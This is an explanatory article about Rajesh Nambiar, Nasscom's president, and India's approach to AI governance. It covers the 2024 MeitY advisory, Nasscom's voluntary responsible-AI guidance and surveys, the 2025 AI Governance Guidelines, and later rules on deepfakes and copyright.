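# Rajesh Nambiar and Nasscom on responsible AI and AI regulation in India

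## Who Rajesh Nambiar is, and Indian AI policy when he took office

Rajesh Nambiar is an Indian technology executive who has been president of Nasscom, the main association of India's technology industry, since October 2024. Nasscom's members include IT services firms, start-ups and the Indian centres of foreign companies, and its president represents them to ministers, regulators and the press. Much of this work now concerns artificial intelligence. Nasscom encourages companies to practise responsible AI, which means building and using AI systems that are fair, explainable, safe, private and accountable, and it publishes voluntary guidance on how to do so. It prefers to regulate AI through existing laws, voluntary measures and narrow amendments, without a new binding AI law.

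India's government has taken a similar approach. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released in November 2025, are not binding. That outcome looked less certain when Nambiar took office. Earlier in 2024, MeitY had told companies to get government permission before offering some AI models to Indian users, then dropped the demand two weeks later.

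### Nambiar's career

Nambiar holds a master's degree in statistics from the Indian Statistical Institute and has worked in corporate technology for more than three decades. According to his biography on the conference site Sched, he spent 18 years at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian IT services company, where he ran the business across the eastern United States. At IBM he oversaw an $8 billion application services division and managed 90,000 people across Asia-Pacific. He then led the Indian arm of Ciena, an American maker of network equipment. In 2020 he joined Cognizant, an American IT services company, where he was responsible for 260,000 staff as chairman and managing director of Cognizant India.

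Nambiar became Nasscom's chairman in 2023, while still running Cognizant India. He had been vice chairman, and he succeeded Anant Maheshwari, a former president of Microsoft India, according to the trade press report *nasscom appoints Rajesh Nambiar as new chairperson*. The chairman is an executive of a member company who heads Nasscom's executive council, while the president runs Nasscom full time. The two posts are easy to confuse because Nambiar has held both, but their holders do not always say the same things. Srikanth Velamakanni, who became chairman in April 2026, put the revenue growth of IT firms among his first priorities, according to Rediff's *Nasscom To Focus On AI Integration And Revenue Growth* (2026).

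Nasscom named Nambiar president-designate in August 2024. He was to succeed Debjani Ghosh, whose term ran until November (Shinde, *Rajesh Nambiar appointed nasscom president-designate, succeeds Ghosh*). Cognizant (2024) announced that his successor there would take over on 1 October, and his biographies date his Nasscom presidency from October. His three stated goals at Nasscom, which do not include AI regulation, are to make talent India's chief competitive advantage, to drive growth, and to raise investment in intellectual property and research.

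### What Nasscom is and whom it represents

Nasscom was founded in 1988. It had 397 members in 1995–96 and now has more than 3,000, according to its *About us* page. Ghosh told Deloitte in an interview that the members include the big Indian exporters (she named Wipro, HCL, TCS and Infosys), smaller Indian firms, start-ups, and global companies that operate in India. Many foreign companies run their own technology or business centres in the country, known as global capability centres (GCCs), and Nasscom has a separate council for these centres.

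Nasscom expected India's tech industry to earn $315 billion in the financial year to March 2026, with more than $246 billion of it (about 78%) coming from exports, according to Indian Startup News' *India's tech industry set to hit $315 billion in FY26*. The United States is by far the largest customer. In November 2024, Nambiar told the journalist Govindraj Ethiraj that it accounted for over 60% of the industry's total, which was then $254 billion, in a conversation available as Nasscom's *India’s Tech Future*.

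An Indian AI rule would affect Nasscom's members unevenly. A company that offers a chatbot to the Indian public falls under MeitY. An IT services firm that builds a claims system for an American insurer answers mainly to the client and to the law where the client does business. For such a firm, a separate Indian law could add a second set of definitions and duties to foreign ones, such as those in the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in every sector. Services firms also tend to apply AI models that other companies have built, so they have a strong interest in how a law divides responsibility between a model's developer and the business that deploys it. One start-up founder told Mohanty and Sahu (2024) that India's competitive advantage lies in applications, and that any rules on deployers should take account of this. Their study, *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, drew on 17 anonymous interviews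 with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars.

Nambiar told Investment Reports (2026) that Nasscom is a bridge between the technology industry and the government, and that it creates balanced dialogue on policy. He said it does not represent any individual company's agenda and that its sole objective is the growth of India's technology industry.

An association with that objective is a lobby. It can stay neutral between TCS and Infosys and still side with the industry against a regulator or a consumer group. Nasscom lists "policy advocacy" among its own aims, and its newsletters contain many examples. In March 2024 it reported that it had asked the state government of Karnataka to review new cab fares for Bengaluru because they did not suit the business model of app-based taxi companies (Nasscom, 2024). It said the fares would also serve drivers and riders badly, but of these groups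 only the companies have a place in a technology association. A month later it noted that India's final licensing policy for exports of information-security products contained key changes it had suggested (Nasscom, 2024).

The word "bridge" is still partly accurate. Nasscom's *What We Do* page lists several joint projects with MeitY, including the INDIAai knowledge portal and FutureSkills Prime, a training programme. In February 2024 Nasscom held a closed-door workshop for government officials on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has made or altered, where industry experts explained how to detect it and trace its origin. So the ministry that leads on AI policy is also a business partner of sorts to Nasscom, and it learns some of what it knows about the technology from companies it may have to regulate. People also move between industry and government. Ghosh is now a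 distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, according to a Carnegie India interview with her. NITI Aayog has since placed her on the expert council for a report about AI and the technology services industry, alongside a senior vice president of Nasscom.

Some activists in Mohanty and Sahu's study said they distrusted industry's lobbying for self-regulation, and others in civil society wanted more room in the discussion for women, gig workers and marginalised groups.

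### The March 2024 advisory

The government had been sending mixed signals on AI regulation for some time. According to Mohanty and Sahu, it told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that included the regulation of "high-risk AI systems". The government then said little on the subject for almost a year.

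Then, on 1 March 2024, the ministry issued an advisory to internet intermediaries (services that carry other people's content, such as social networks) and "platforms". The text, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), built on an earlier advisory of December 2023 and told companies to:

- get the government's explicit permission before making "under-testing / unreliable" AI models available to users on the Indian internet, and label the output as possibly unreliable;
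- make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections;
- attach a permanent label or identifier to AI-generated material that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake, so that its origin could be traced;
- report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

A general election was approaching. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to an answer that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

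The advisory's legal force was doubtful from the start. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law, and the ministry conceded this. But a company's lawyers could hardly tell it to ignore the document. MeitY had included a reminder that breaches of the Information Technology Act could lead to prosecution, and TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* quotes Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister, as saying the advisory was "signalling that this is the future of regulation".

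Founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to the law site IPRMENTLAW. Start-ups warned that the permission rule could end their ventures before they had a working product, and that it would favour large firms with the staff to handle compliance, according to Nachiappan (2024), in *India’s Nimble AI Approach*. Developers, founders and lawyers who contributed to Hasgeek's *AI ecosystem feedback on MeitY’s Advisory* complained that they could not tell whom the advisory covered, what process and standards would apply, or what would happen to a company that did not comply.

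Chandrasekhar tried to calm them on 4 March by posting that only "significant platforms" would need permission and that start-ups would not. He did not say what made a platform significant, which Deccan Herald noted in its headline, *AI advisory not aimed at startups, says minister without clarifying term*. Nachiappan, a research fellow at the National University of Singapore, thought the clarifications added to the confusion. MeitY had also never defined an "unreliable" model. Every large language model sometimes produces false statements, so on a literal reading the permission rule could have covered all of them.

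On 15 March, a day before the companies' reports were due, MeitY replaced the advisory with a new one that no longer asked anyone to seek permission but kept much of the rest. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (AZB & Partners, 2024) says the change was "presumably" a response to industry concerns. In its April newsletter, Nasscom listed, without giving an opinion, what the new version still asked for: safeguards against bias and threats to elections, warnings on the output of under-tested models, and labels on synthetic media.

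The reversal suggests a divided government at least as much as the nimble one Nachiappan sees in it. An official told Mohanty and Sahu that the first advisory came from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. MeitY favoured a "light touch", while another official who worked on AI policy said the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. A member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention". In the same month as the two advisories, the government also launched the IndiaAI Mission, with an initial budget of 10,300 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for computing power, models, data, skills and safety work.

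Nambiar inherited roughly this position. The replacement advisory was still in force in November 2024. A sub-committee convened by MeitY had drafted a report on AI regulation, but the government had not published it. The Reserve Bank of India, which regulates banking, and the telecoms regulator had begun to set out the risks of AI in their industries. Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the time being. People disagreed about whether self-regulation was enough, which binding rules should be introduced, and when.

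### Debjani Ghosh's position

Under Nambiar's predecessor, Ghosh, Nasscom was openly critical of the focus on AI regulation. CIOTechOutlook's *Overemphasis on Regulation Could Impede India's AI Growth* (2024) reports that, at an event in New Delhi two weeks before the first advisory, she said the best way to distract the government was to get it focused on regulation, which would take it "years and years" to work out. She cited an IBM finding that fewer than 35% of companies worldwide were using AI effectively, which she called terribly low, and blamed the "massive debate of regulation" for holding companies back. She also didn't think anyone was ready to write the rules, saying, "None of us know what to regulate, because AI is changing on us."

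She said India had to have a governance framework, but that a regulator could plan at best for the next five months, not the next 50 years. She therefore wanted regulatory sandboxes to become a mainstream form of regulation. In a sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision and relaxed rules, so that the regulator can see what happens before it settles on permanent ones. Nasscom had also issued voluntary guidelines on generative AI in June 2023.

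After the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, she returned to the theme with Chen in *End the AI hype and get deploying, says India's NASSCOM President*. She said governments were thinking about regulation in terms of existential risk when they should think about it in terms of opportunity. She added that the world had seen plenty of good pilot projects but no deployment at scale.

The advisory bore out part of her case within weeks, because MeitY had tried to regulate something it could not define. Her claim about what caused the shortfall is weaker, since India had no binding AI law in February 2024 and the IBM figure covered companies worldwide, under very different rules. Talk of regulation may have made some companies cautious, but she offered no evidence that it explained much of the shortfall. Costs, skills and the quality of the tools are obvious alternative explanations.

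### Nambiar's view in November 2024

Nambiar's conversation with Ethiraj took place shortly after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Like Ghosh, he saw a gap between pilots and real use, but he did not blame regulators for it. He said Indian IT companies were constantly talking to their clients about generative AI and building many trial projects, but these had not turned into large projects across whole enterprises. He had seen gains in individual productivity, customer service and cybersecurity, but no big American bank or insurer that had transformed itself with the technology. He estimated that over 90% of existing systems had no AI, and he expected companies to replace them only gradually.

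Later figures suggest he was right to be cautious. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates AI revenue at more than $10–12 billion for the year to March 2026, or between 3% and 4% of the industry's total.

Nambiar spoke only briefly about responsible AI. He said that companies were beginning to discuss how to build AI systems "the right way", with enough security in them, but he did not say what the right way was or who should check. The government policy he discussed at length was American. He said that stricter rules on H-1B visas, which let US employers bring in skilled foreign workers, would restrict the movement of Indian talent, though Indian firms had cut their dependence on such visas by 60% in eight years. The visa rules were the more pressing worry for the industry because it earns most of its money in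 the United States.

Nambiar repeated a line he said he had always used, that AI would not replace jobs but "people with AI will replace people without AI". He expected churn among those who did routine work and could not adapt. He thought AI might create more jobs than it removed, but he gave no numbers and said the industry would have to wait and see. He advised young engineers to cultivate "learnability", the ability to switch to a new technology every three or four years, and not to base their careers on generative AI or any other single skill.

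Nambiar compared the shift to AI with Y2K, the effort to fix older software that could not handle dates after 1999. Indian firms had built a large business on that work, and it vanished on 1 January 2000. They survived, he said, because they had come to know their clients' systems so well that they could sell maintenance and then new development. He thought AI called for a similar pivot, since it would change how companies write software, maintain it and run business processes. The end of Y2K work left intact the firms' basic model of earning more by employing more people. AI may weaken that model, a difference he did not dwell on. By October 2026 he was making a similar point, writing in *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls* that the link between revenue and headcount was weakening (Nambiar, 2026).

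## Nasscom's voluntary guidance on responsible AI

Nasscom started publishing voluntary guidance on responsible AI two years before Nambiar became its president. It released a Responsible AI Resource Kit in October 2022 and guidelines for generative AI in June 2023. The Developer's Playbook, its most detailed checklist, came out in November 2024, about two months into his term.

### The Resource Kit of 2022

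Nasscom made the Resource Kit with Microsoft, IBM Research, Deloitte, TCS and the Indian AI company Fractal Analytics, according to the journalist Aryaman Gupta in *Industry body Nasscom launches responsible AI hub and resource kit*. A company can use the kit to check its AI systems against ethical standards and set up internal structures for managing the risks. Nasscom calls the kit "self-regulation guidance" on its web page *Advancing Safe and Trustworthy AI Futures for All*.

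The part for engineers and designers, available as IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Architect's Guide*, follows an AI project from the first idea to monitoring after launch. It recommends that companies look early for several kinds of harm, such as gender bias in recruitment or lending systems, and discourage or postpone any use whose harms outweigh its benefits. It also recommends regular audits by both internal and outside auditors. The guidance is not specific to any industry, and Akbar Mohammed of Fractal, a leading contributor, told IndiaAI that "anybody" could use the framework.

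### The 2023 guidelines for generative AI

The 2023 guidelines cover systems that create text, images, audio or video, and give separate duties to three groups. The law firm summary Fox Mandal's *NASSCOM Unveils Guidelines For Generative AI* and an editorial in Business Standard describe them as follows:

- Researchers should follow privacy norms and tell the public about their projects, including the goals, methods and training data. They should publish their findings openly where they can.
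- Developers should assess risks and keep internal oversight for as long as the product exists. They should obey data protection and intellectual property rules when they train a model, audit it for harmful bias, and disclose where its data and algorithms came from.
- Users should obey the terms of service, respect other people's rights and not spread disinformation.

Disclosure is the most demanding duty for developers, but it has two large exceptions. It covers only non-proprietary technical information, and developers can also withhold data sources and algorithms by showing that disclosure could endanger public safety, according to IT Voice's *Nasscom releases guidelines for responsible AI aimed at researchers, developers and users*. In practice, the developer would decide whether either exception applied. Business Standard described the disclosures as "mandatory", but Nasscom has no power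 to require them.

Nasscom wanted the guidelines to create a common understanding of "normative obligations" (quoted in Law.asia's *Nasscom releases guidelines to define AI frameworks*). The magazine Frontline pointed out that they were not an operating manual. Anivar Aravind, a technologist in Bengaluru, told Frontline that it was good for the industry to write its own principles, but that the rollout of AI needed more attention because India had limited datasets and a higher potential for bias. In *NASSCOM issues guidelines on research, development and use of Generative AI* (2023), MediaNama questioned how, "if at all", anyone would implement the guidelines.

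### The Developer's Playbook

The Playbook partly answers MediaNama's question. Staff at Nasscom and the law firm Anand and Anand wrote it, and dozens of outsiders commented on it. Most of the outsiders worked for companies, including TCS, Infosys, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, though a few came from universities and civil society groups such as the Centre for Internet and Society.

Nasscom (2024) announced the Playbook on 29 November 2024 and presented it as a commitment it shared with the government. Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who runs the IndiaAI Mission, wrote a foreword. OpenGov Asia reported that he had also launched the Resource Kit in 2022, when he headed the government's e-governance division. Sangeeta Gupta, Nasscom's chief strategy officer, and Ankit Bose, its head of AI, spoke for the association. Nambiar appears in neither the announcement nor the Playbook's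 credits, and most of the work probably took place before he arrived.

Nasscom's *The Developer's Playbook for Responsible AI in India* (2024) contains three guides. One is for discriminative models, which sort cases into classes or predict outcomes, one is for generative models, and one is for applications built on either. Each guide divides a project into four stages, lists the risks at each stage, and gives short instructions, called prompts, for reducing them. In condensed form, the guide for discriminative models looks like this:

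| Stage | Risks | Some of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | The model does not suit its purpose; nobody is accountable for it | Write down the purpose and whom the model could harm; choose measures of performance; settle who oversees it |
| Data | Breaches of privacy law; biased or illegal outputs; use of data without permission; leaks | Get consent where the law requires it; check that the data represent the people affected |
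| Design, development and testing | Misuse of other companies' models or code; weak security; too little transparency; outputs nobody can explain | Test for unfair treatment of groups; have people attack the model to find its flaws; include a way to shut it down |
| Deployment, monitoring and maintenance | Uncontrolled release; misuse by others | Release to a few users first; watch for falling performance; handle complaints; be ready to withdraw the model |

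The other two guides are similar. The guide for generative models asks developers to make "reasonable efforts" to label outputs as AI-generated, but has no entry on explaining them. The guide for applications includes an entry on explaining outputs and also asks developers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine.

### A loan-screening model as an example

Nasscom advises developers at the conception stage to list the people a model affects, define the types of error it can make and plan how to measure them. For example, a bank's model for predicting loan repayment can reject an applicant who would have repaid or approve one who then defaults. The bank loses money on the default, while the wrongly rejected applicant bears much of the harm from the other error. The Playbook lets the bank decide how many errors of each kind are acceptable.

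At the data stage, the developer asks an expert whether the applicants' data count as "publicly available" or the bank's purpose is a "legitimate use" under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. If neither is true, the bank needs each applicant's consent and must tell them what data it is collecting, why, and how to withdraw consent or complain. The developer should also check that the data are accurate, because the model will affect decisions about the applicants.

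If an applicant later withdraws consent, the bank should erase the data unless another law requires the bank to keep it. Where erasure is "technically infeasible", the Playbook tells the developer to record the problem for internal risk assessors or outside auditors. This could come up often, because it is hard to remove one person's data from a model already trained on it. Nasscom does not claim that recording the problem would satisfy the Act.

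A model can discriminate by religion or caste even without data on either, by using information that stands in for them, such as an applicant's postcode. The research firm IMA India calls this proxy discrimination. The Playbook's prompts to use representative data and to test for unfair treatment of groups should help to catch it, but Nasscom does not specify how to measure fairness or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The reference list includes a 2023 government standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, but the prompts don't refer to it.

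The developer must then decide whether the model's outputs need explaining, either because a law requires it or because users expect it. Nasscom considers explanations most critical where "fundamental rights or matters of life and safety" are involved, and a developer could argue either way about whether a refused loan qualifies. IndiaAI's older Architect's Guide is more useful here because it works through this case. A data scientist needs to see the model's overall reasoning to make sure it does not rely on accidental patterns. A loan officer needs the reasons for a single recommendation. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a different answer next time.

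Before launch, the developer should confirm that the model meets the sectoral regulator's standards, which for a bank are those of the Reserve Bank of India. The bank would first try the model on a small group, then keep checking whether its predictions remain accurate as borrowers and the economy change. It should also have a team to answer complaints and a plan for withdrawing the model if something goes wrong.

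### What the Playbook leaves open

A developer who followed all these prompts would probably build a better model than one who followed none. But Nasscom tells developers not to read any prompt in an "absolute or rigid manner", and repeatedly advises them to "consult appropriate experts within or outside your company". Some developers can skip whole prompts. Those who release open-source models may be unable to monitor how others use them, and those who build general-purpose models may be unable to foresee local conditions. This flexibility is reasonable, since a spam filter does not need the same checks as a loan model, but a company could do very little and still say it had followed the Playbook.

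Nasscom also warns that the Playbook is not "an accountability framework" for dividing responsibility among the companies involved. If an IT services firm adapts an American model for an Indian bank and the adapted model discriminates, the Playbook does not settle whether the developer, the IT firm or the bank should have prevented it. Nasscom advises them to agree on their roles in contracts. It has members on both sides of such disputes, so it would have been hard for the association to favor one side.

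Responsibility within a company is also vague. Nasscom defines a developer as a "natural person", so the Playbook is addressed to individual engineers, many of whom have little say over company policy. One prompt is to check whether their company has a complaints procedure for personal data, but it includes no advice for an engineer who finds that there isn't one.

The Playbook also has no guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and are now widely used. Nasscom said users could expect future versions, and agents would be an obvious subject for one.

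### How mature companies say they are

Nasscom's most recent figures on responsible AI come from an October and November 2025 survey of 574 senior executives at companies that develop or use AI in India, according to Analytics India Magazine's *60% AI-ready Firms Mature on Responsible AI, Gaps Persist*. About 30% of businesses reported mature practices, and another 45% were putting formal frameworks in place. The 60% in the magazine's headline applies only to businesses that were confident about expanding their use of AI responsibly.

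Nasscom released the survey results in January 2026 at a conference where Nambiar said the rapid deployment of AI had already made responsibility and trust necessary (Business Today, 2026). The most common problem was hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The Tribune reported in *30% Indian businesses have responsible AI practices* that 56% of respondents had experienced them, compared with 36% for privacy violations and 29% for unintended bias.

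An earlier survey makes it possible to look for change. Nasscom's *The State of Responsible AI in India 2023* (2023), which came out while Ghosh was president, covered 535 executives. Each chose one of four levels for their business:

- matured: responsible AI practices and policies are in place;
- advancing: the business has taken formal steps towards them;
- exploring: it has basic awareness but no formal strategy;
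- lagging: it has no such practices.

About 30% chose each of the first three levels and 10% chose the last. The executives then answered nine self-assessment questions on data protection, cybersecurity, diversity in development, monitoring, documentation, transparency and explainability, liability, human-centred design, and regulatory compliance. They were most confident about data protection (49%) and least confident about regulatory compliance (59%).

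| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mature practices, all businesses | 30% | 30% |
| Formal steps under way | 30% | 45% |
| Mature: large enterprises | 43% | 46% |
| Mature: small and medium-sized enterprises | 28% | 20% |
| Mature: start-ups | 19% | 16% |
| Mature: banking, finance and insurance | 38% | 35% |
| Mature: healthcare | 21% | 18% |
| Mature businesses with an AI ethics board | 55% | 65% |
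| Biggest barrier: lack of good data | 33% | 43% |
| Biggest barrier: regulatory uncertainty | 23% | 20% |
| Biggest barrier: shortage of skilled staff | 26% | 15% |

The share of mature businesses did not grow in two years, but the share at the two lowest maturity levels fell from about 40% to about 25%. Smaller companies and start-ups both reported lower maturity than in 2023, although The Tribune described them as "gaining ground". These declines may be unreliable, because the 2023 sample included only 64 small and medium-sized enterprises. Executives may also have judged their own companies more strictly as they learned what responsible AI involves.

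Neither survey can show what companies actually do. In 2023 Nasscom did not inspect anyone's systems, and each executive decided what "matured" meant. The nine questions are a weak check because the same person answered them, and Nasscom did not print their wording. Nasscom also found its respondents through a public call online and at its own events, which probably skewed the sample towards companies interested in the subject. It accurately called the exercise a "dipstick survey" of the industry's "beliefs and perceptions", but headlines about the share of Indian businesses that are mature tend to omit that description.

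The Reserve Bank of India has asked banks and financial technology firms about specific practices, and the results it published in August 2025 are much less flattering. According to IMA India's summary, only 35% of the firms that used AI had checked their systems for bias and fairness, and then only during development. Only 15% used tools to interpret how their models reached decisions, 14% carried out regular audits, and 10% had procedures for reducing bias. The Playbook recommends most of these practices. Nasscom's respondents were a different group and may well work for better-run firms. Still, the 14% figure for regular audits is hard to reconcile with the 35% of financial businesses that told Nasscom a few months later that their practices were mature.

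### Guidance without enforcement

The main weakness of all this guidance is that nobody can enforce it. Nasscom does not make companies sign up to the Playbook or report on their use of it, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. A rejected loan applicant could not use it to challenge the bank. Some of the prompts restate binding law, especially on personal data, but that law applies anyway. The most realistic way to make the prompts binding may be for clients to write them into contracts with suppliers, though this would protect the client more directly than the public.

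Nasscom gives several reasons for relying on voluntary guidance. Its responsible AI programme page cites the need to "optimally balance" innovation and growth with public safety. The Playbook adds that risks and safety practices are changing quickly, and that what counts as safe depends on the commercial setting. Singh argued in his foreword that voluntary adherence would prepare the industry for future regulation. Nasscom also published its 2023 survey partly to guide "positive regulation", so it does not present voluntary guidance as a replacement for all regulation.

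These are good reasons to keep the prompts flexible, but weaker reasons to have no outside check, because a company could choose its own tests and still have to publish the results or show them to an auditor. Voluntary guidance also can't do much for the fifth of businesses that named regulatory uncertainty as their biggest barrier, since only the government and the courts can settle what the law requires.

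Some of the doubt comes from within the industry. Syed Ahmed, who heads responsible AI at Infosys and commented on the Playbook, wrote in Infosys' *Market Scan Report* (2026) that companies had adopted responsible AI principles under an "implicit compact" to act in good faith and build towards compliance. "That compact assumed time," he wrote, and by June 2026 he thought it had run out, because enforcement, liability and failures of the technology were all arriving at once. Amnesty International goes further. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism for failing to deliver binding human* (2026) reports that Amnesty, commenting on India's AI summit of February 2026, said voluntary pledges and industry standards cannot replace enforceable rules.

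In June 2026 Nasscom held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi with the B-Tech Project, the part of the UN human rights office that works on technology companies. Officials, executives, academics and civil society groups attended. IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reports that Nasscom wanted governance rules that were "workable on the ground" in countries with limited resources and very diverse users. The UN project asked for human rights due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, in which a company looks for the harm it may do to people's rights and acts to prevent it.

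The participants discussed audits, benchmarking, impact assessments and complaints procedures that people can easily use. The Playbook already recommends versions of most of these, so the consultation's main contribution was to start from the rights of the people affected. Nasscom's statement on the meeting does not mention any company committing to adopt these measures.

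## The case against a separate AI law, and the call for binding rules

In November 2025 India's government decided against a separate AI law, and Nasscom said the decision closely matched its own position. By July 2026 the government was preparing to draft such a law. In October Nasscom's chairman, Srikanth Velamakanni, called for binding rules. Nambiar himself does not appear to have argued publicly against an AI law, so the industry's case against one comes from Nasscom's statements.

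### The India AI Governance Guidelines

In January 2025 MeitY published its sub-committee's draft report on AI governance for public comment. The draft proposed a database of AI incidents and a committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries. The final *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which MeitY released on 5 November, include versions of both.

The Guidelines contain seven principles: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness, accountability, understandable systems, and safety and resilience. They leave companies considerable discretion. According to a summary from PIB, the government's press office, companies must explain their systems only as far as is "technically feasible". Their accountability should depend on their role, the risk of harm and the precautions expected of them, and can come from "market-led mechanisms" as well as policy.

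MeitY also proposed three bodies: an AI Governance Group to oversee strategy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute to test systems and do safety research. None would be a central AI regulator, and enforcement would stay with sectoral regulators.

Some of those regulators have started work. The Reserve Bank published an AI framework in August 2025, and the telecoms regulator released draft guidelines on responsible AI in October 2026, according to Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*. But this arrangement works best in industries that already have a strong regulator. For example, the Reserve Bank supervises a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers, but no equivalent regulator supervises an employer that uses it to reject job applicants.

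Press accounts differ on the safety institute's status. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) says the government has established it. A week later, Hindustan Times published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The disagreement may be about what the institute can do. Chetan Mangalwedhe, chief executive of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India's immediate priority was the ability to test AI systems independently.

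The Guidelines state that "a separate AI law is not needed at this stage". At the launch S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said regulation was "not the priority today" but that the government would legislate if needed (Outlook Business' *Govt to Focus on Innovation in AI Space, Regulate When Required*). In December the government told the upper house of Parliament much the same.

### Nasscom's statement of November 2025

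Nasscom welcomed the Guidelines two days after their release, praising them for choosing "coordination over control". In its statement, reported in Lokmat Times' *India's AI guidelines favour coordination over control* (2025), Nasscom said lawmakers should first rely on existing statutes, look for real gaps in them, and close those gaps with targeted amendments. They should consider a horizontal law, meaning one that covers AI in every sector, only after that. Nasscom also wanted policymakers to learn from actual incidents and "avoid regulating hypothetical harms".

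Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly rejects health claims. Under Nasscom's approach, policyholders would first rely on existing consumer and insurance law. The insurer would report the error to an incident-reporting system that did not punish it for doing so, and other insurers could check their own systems for the same fault. If those laws did not cover the company that built the model, Parliament could amend the relevant provision. Nasscom also supports "graded liability", so the insurer and the developer would not necessarily bear the same responsibility.

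A narrow amendment that addresses a known failure has clear advantages over the March 2024 advisory, which did not define "unreliable" models. Lawmakers have a better idea of what to prohibit when they start from a known failure, and a small company can follow a narrow amendment more easily than a new code with its own definitions.

However, the approach depends heavily on people finding and reporting incidents. A policyholder may never learn that software rejected the claim, and an insurer has little reason to report an error that nobody else has noticed. Immunity from punishment removes one reason to hide a mistake, but the insurer could still fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Even when reporting works, some people are harmed before anyone can learn from the mistake. That may be tolerable for a billing error that the insurer can refund, but it is much less so for a cyberattack that shuts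 down hospitals.

Nasscom called the Guidelines' sentence on a separate law "a near-verbatim reflection of our position". It went further in the version of the statement in The Week's *AI Governance Guidelines balanced innovation-centred Nasscom* (2025), saying the Guidelines implement a model that "the industry, led by Nasscom, has consistently proposed".

The match doesn't show how much influence Nasscom had. Mohanty and Sahu had already found little demand for a comprehensive law in 2024. Krishnan said in December 2025 that his own inclination was always to avoid a new law unless absolutely necessary, according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. Nasscom may have shaped some of the details, but MeitY probably needed little persuading on the main point. Nasscom's statement gave little weight to the words "at this stage", which turned out to be very important.

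### Nambiar's speech of January 2026

Nambiar's fullest public remarks on the dangers of AI came on 22 January 2026, at Nasscom's conference on responsible AI in Noida. According to *AI is now a foundation of governance and growth* (Padmanabhan, 2026), he said companies and governments were already deploying systems that could learn, decide, persuade people and act on a scale that human judgment could not cope with. He stressed that this was happening in real markets and democracies, not just in research papers.

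He said that without responsibility, AI "also scales harm in many ways". Bias becomes invisible, nobody can explain or trace decisions, errors spread through whole systems, and it becomes unclear who is accountable. He named deepfakes and AI-powered misinformation as growing risks, especially in India, and said automated systems were making "life-altering decisions" with very little transparency or recourse.

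His remedy was to design trust into AI systems from the start and to move responsible AI "from principles to production". He thought India could lead the world in trusted AI. He disagreed that regulation would kill innovation, saying "actually, it will enable it even better".

Nambiar did not ask for an AI law or name any rule he wanted. Just before that line, he had said that responsible AI was not meant to "break innovation", and he may have been using "regulation" loosely for responsible practice in general. Nasscom's November statement also accepted enforcement by sectoral regulators, so his remark can be consistent with it.

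His list of harms is harder to reconcile with the November statement. A person who loses a loan or a job to an automated decision and has no way to challenge it has suffered an actual harm. By Nasscom's own method, lawmakers should check whether existing law provides a remedy and amend it if it doesn't. Nambiar described the problem well but left out this step, and voluntary guidance cannot replace it.

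### Labels, copyright and personal data

The government first tried narrow amendments in February 2026, when it changed its rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act. It defined synthetic content as AI-created or altered material that appears real, and excluded routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. Platforms such as X and Instagram must remove such content within three hours when a court or a competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The changes also require labels on deepfakes. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, calls the changes India's first binding rules specific to AI.

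These rules are close to what Nasscom had recommended in general terms. They use an existing statute, deal with a harm that has already occurred and contain exceptions for ordinary uses. They also apply mainly to platforms, so they would barely affect an IT services firm that writes claims software for an insurer.

The government has since proposed a stricter version that would require a clear label to stay visible for as long as the synthetic image or video is on screen. Viewers who join halfway through a fake speech would then still see a warning. But although the rule's subject is narrow, it could also require labels on a great deal of harmless material, such as advertisements with realistic AI-generated actors that deceive nobody about anything important.

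Copyright has produced a more open dispute. In December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which handles copyright policy, published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to and would pay royalties through a central body, and rights holders could not refuse. Nasscom sat on the committee behind the proposal and formally dissented. It wanted a copyright exception for text and data mining that let owners opt out.

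Both sides were therefore asking to change how copyright law treats AI training, and the main question was who should pay. The department's plan would pay a novelist but would not let her keep her books out of a model. Nasscom's would let her keep them out, but a developer could use them for free if she did not object. Nasscom's plan is cheaper for developers and would give owners more control, provided that owners know about the opt-out and developers respect it.

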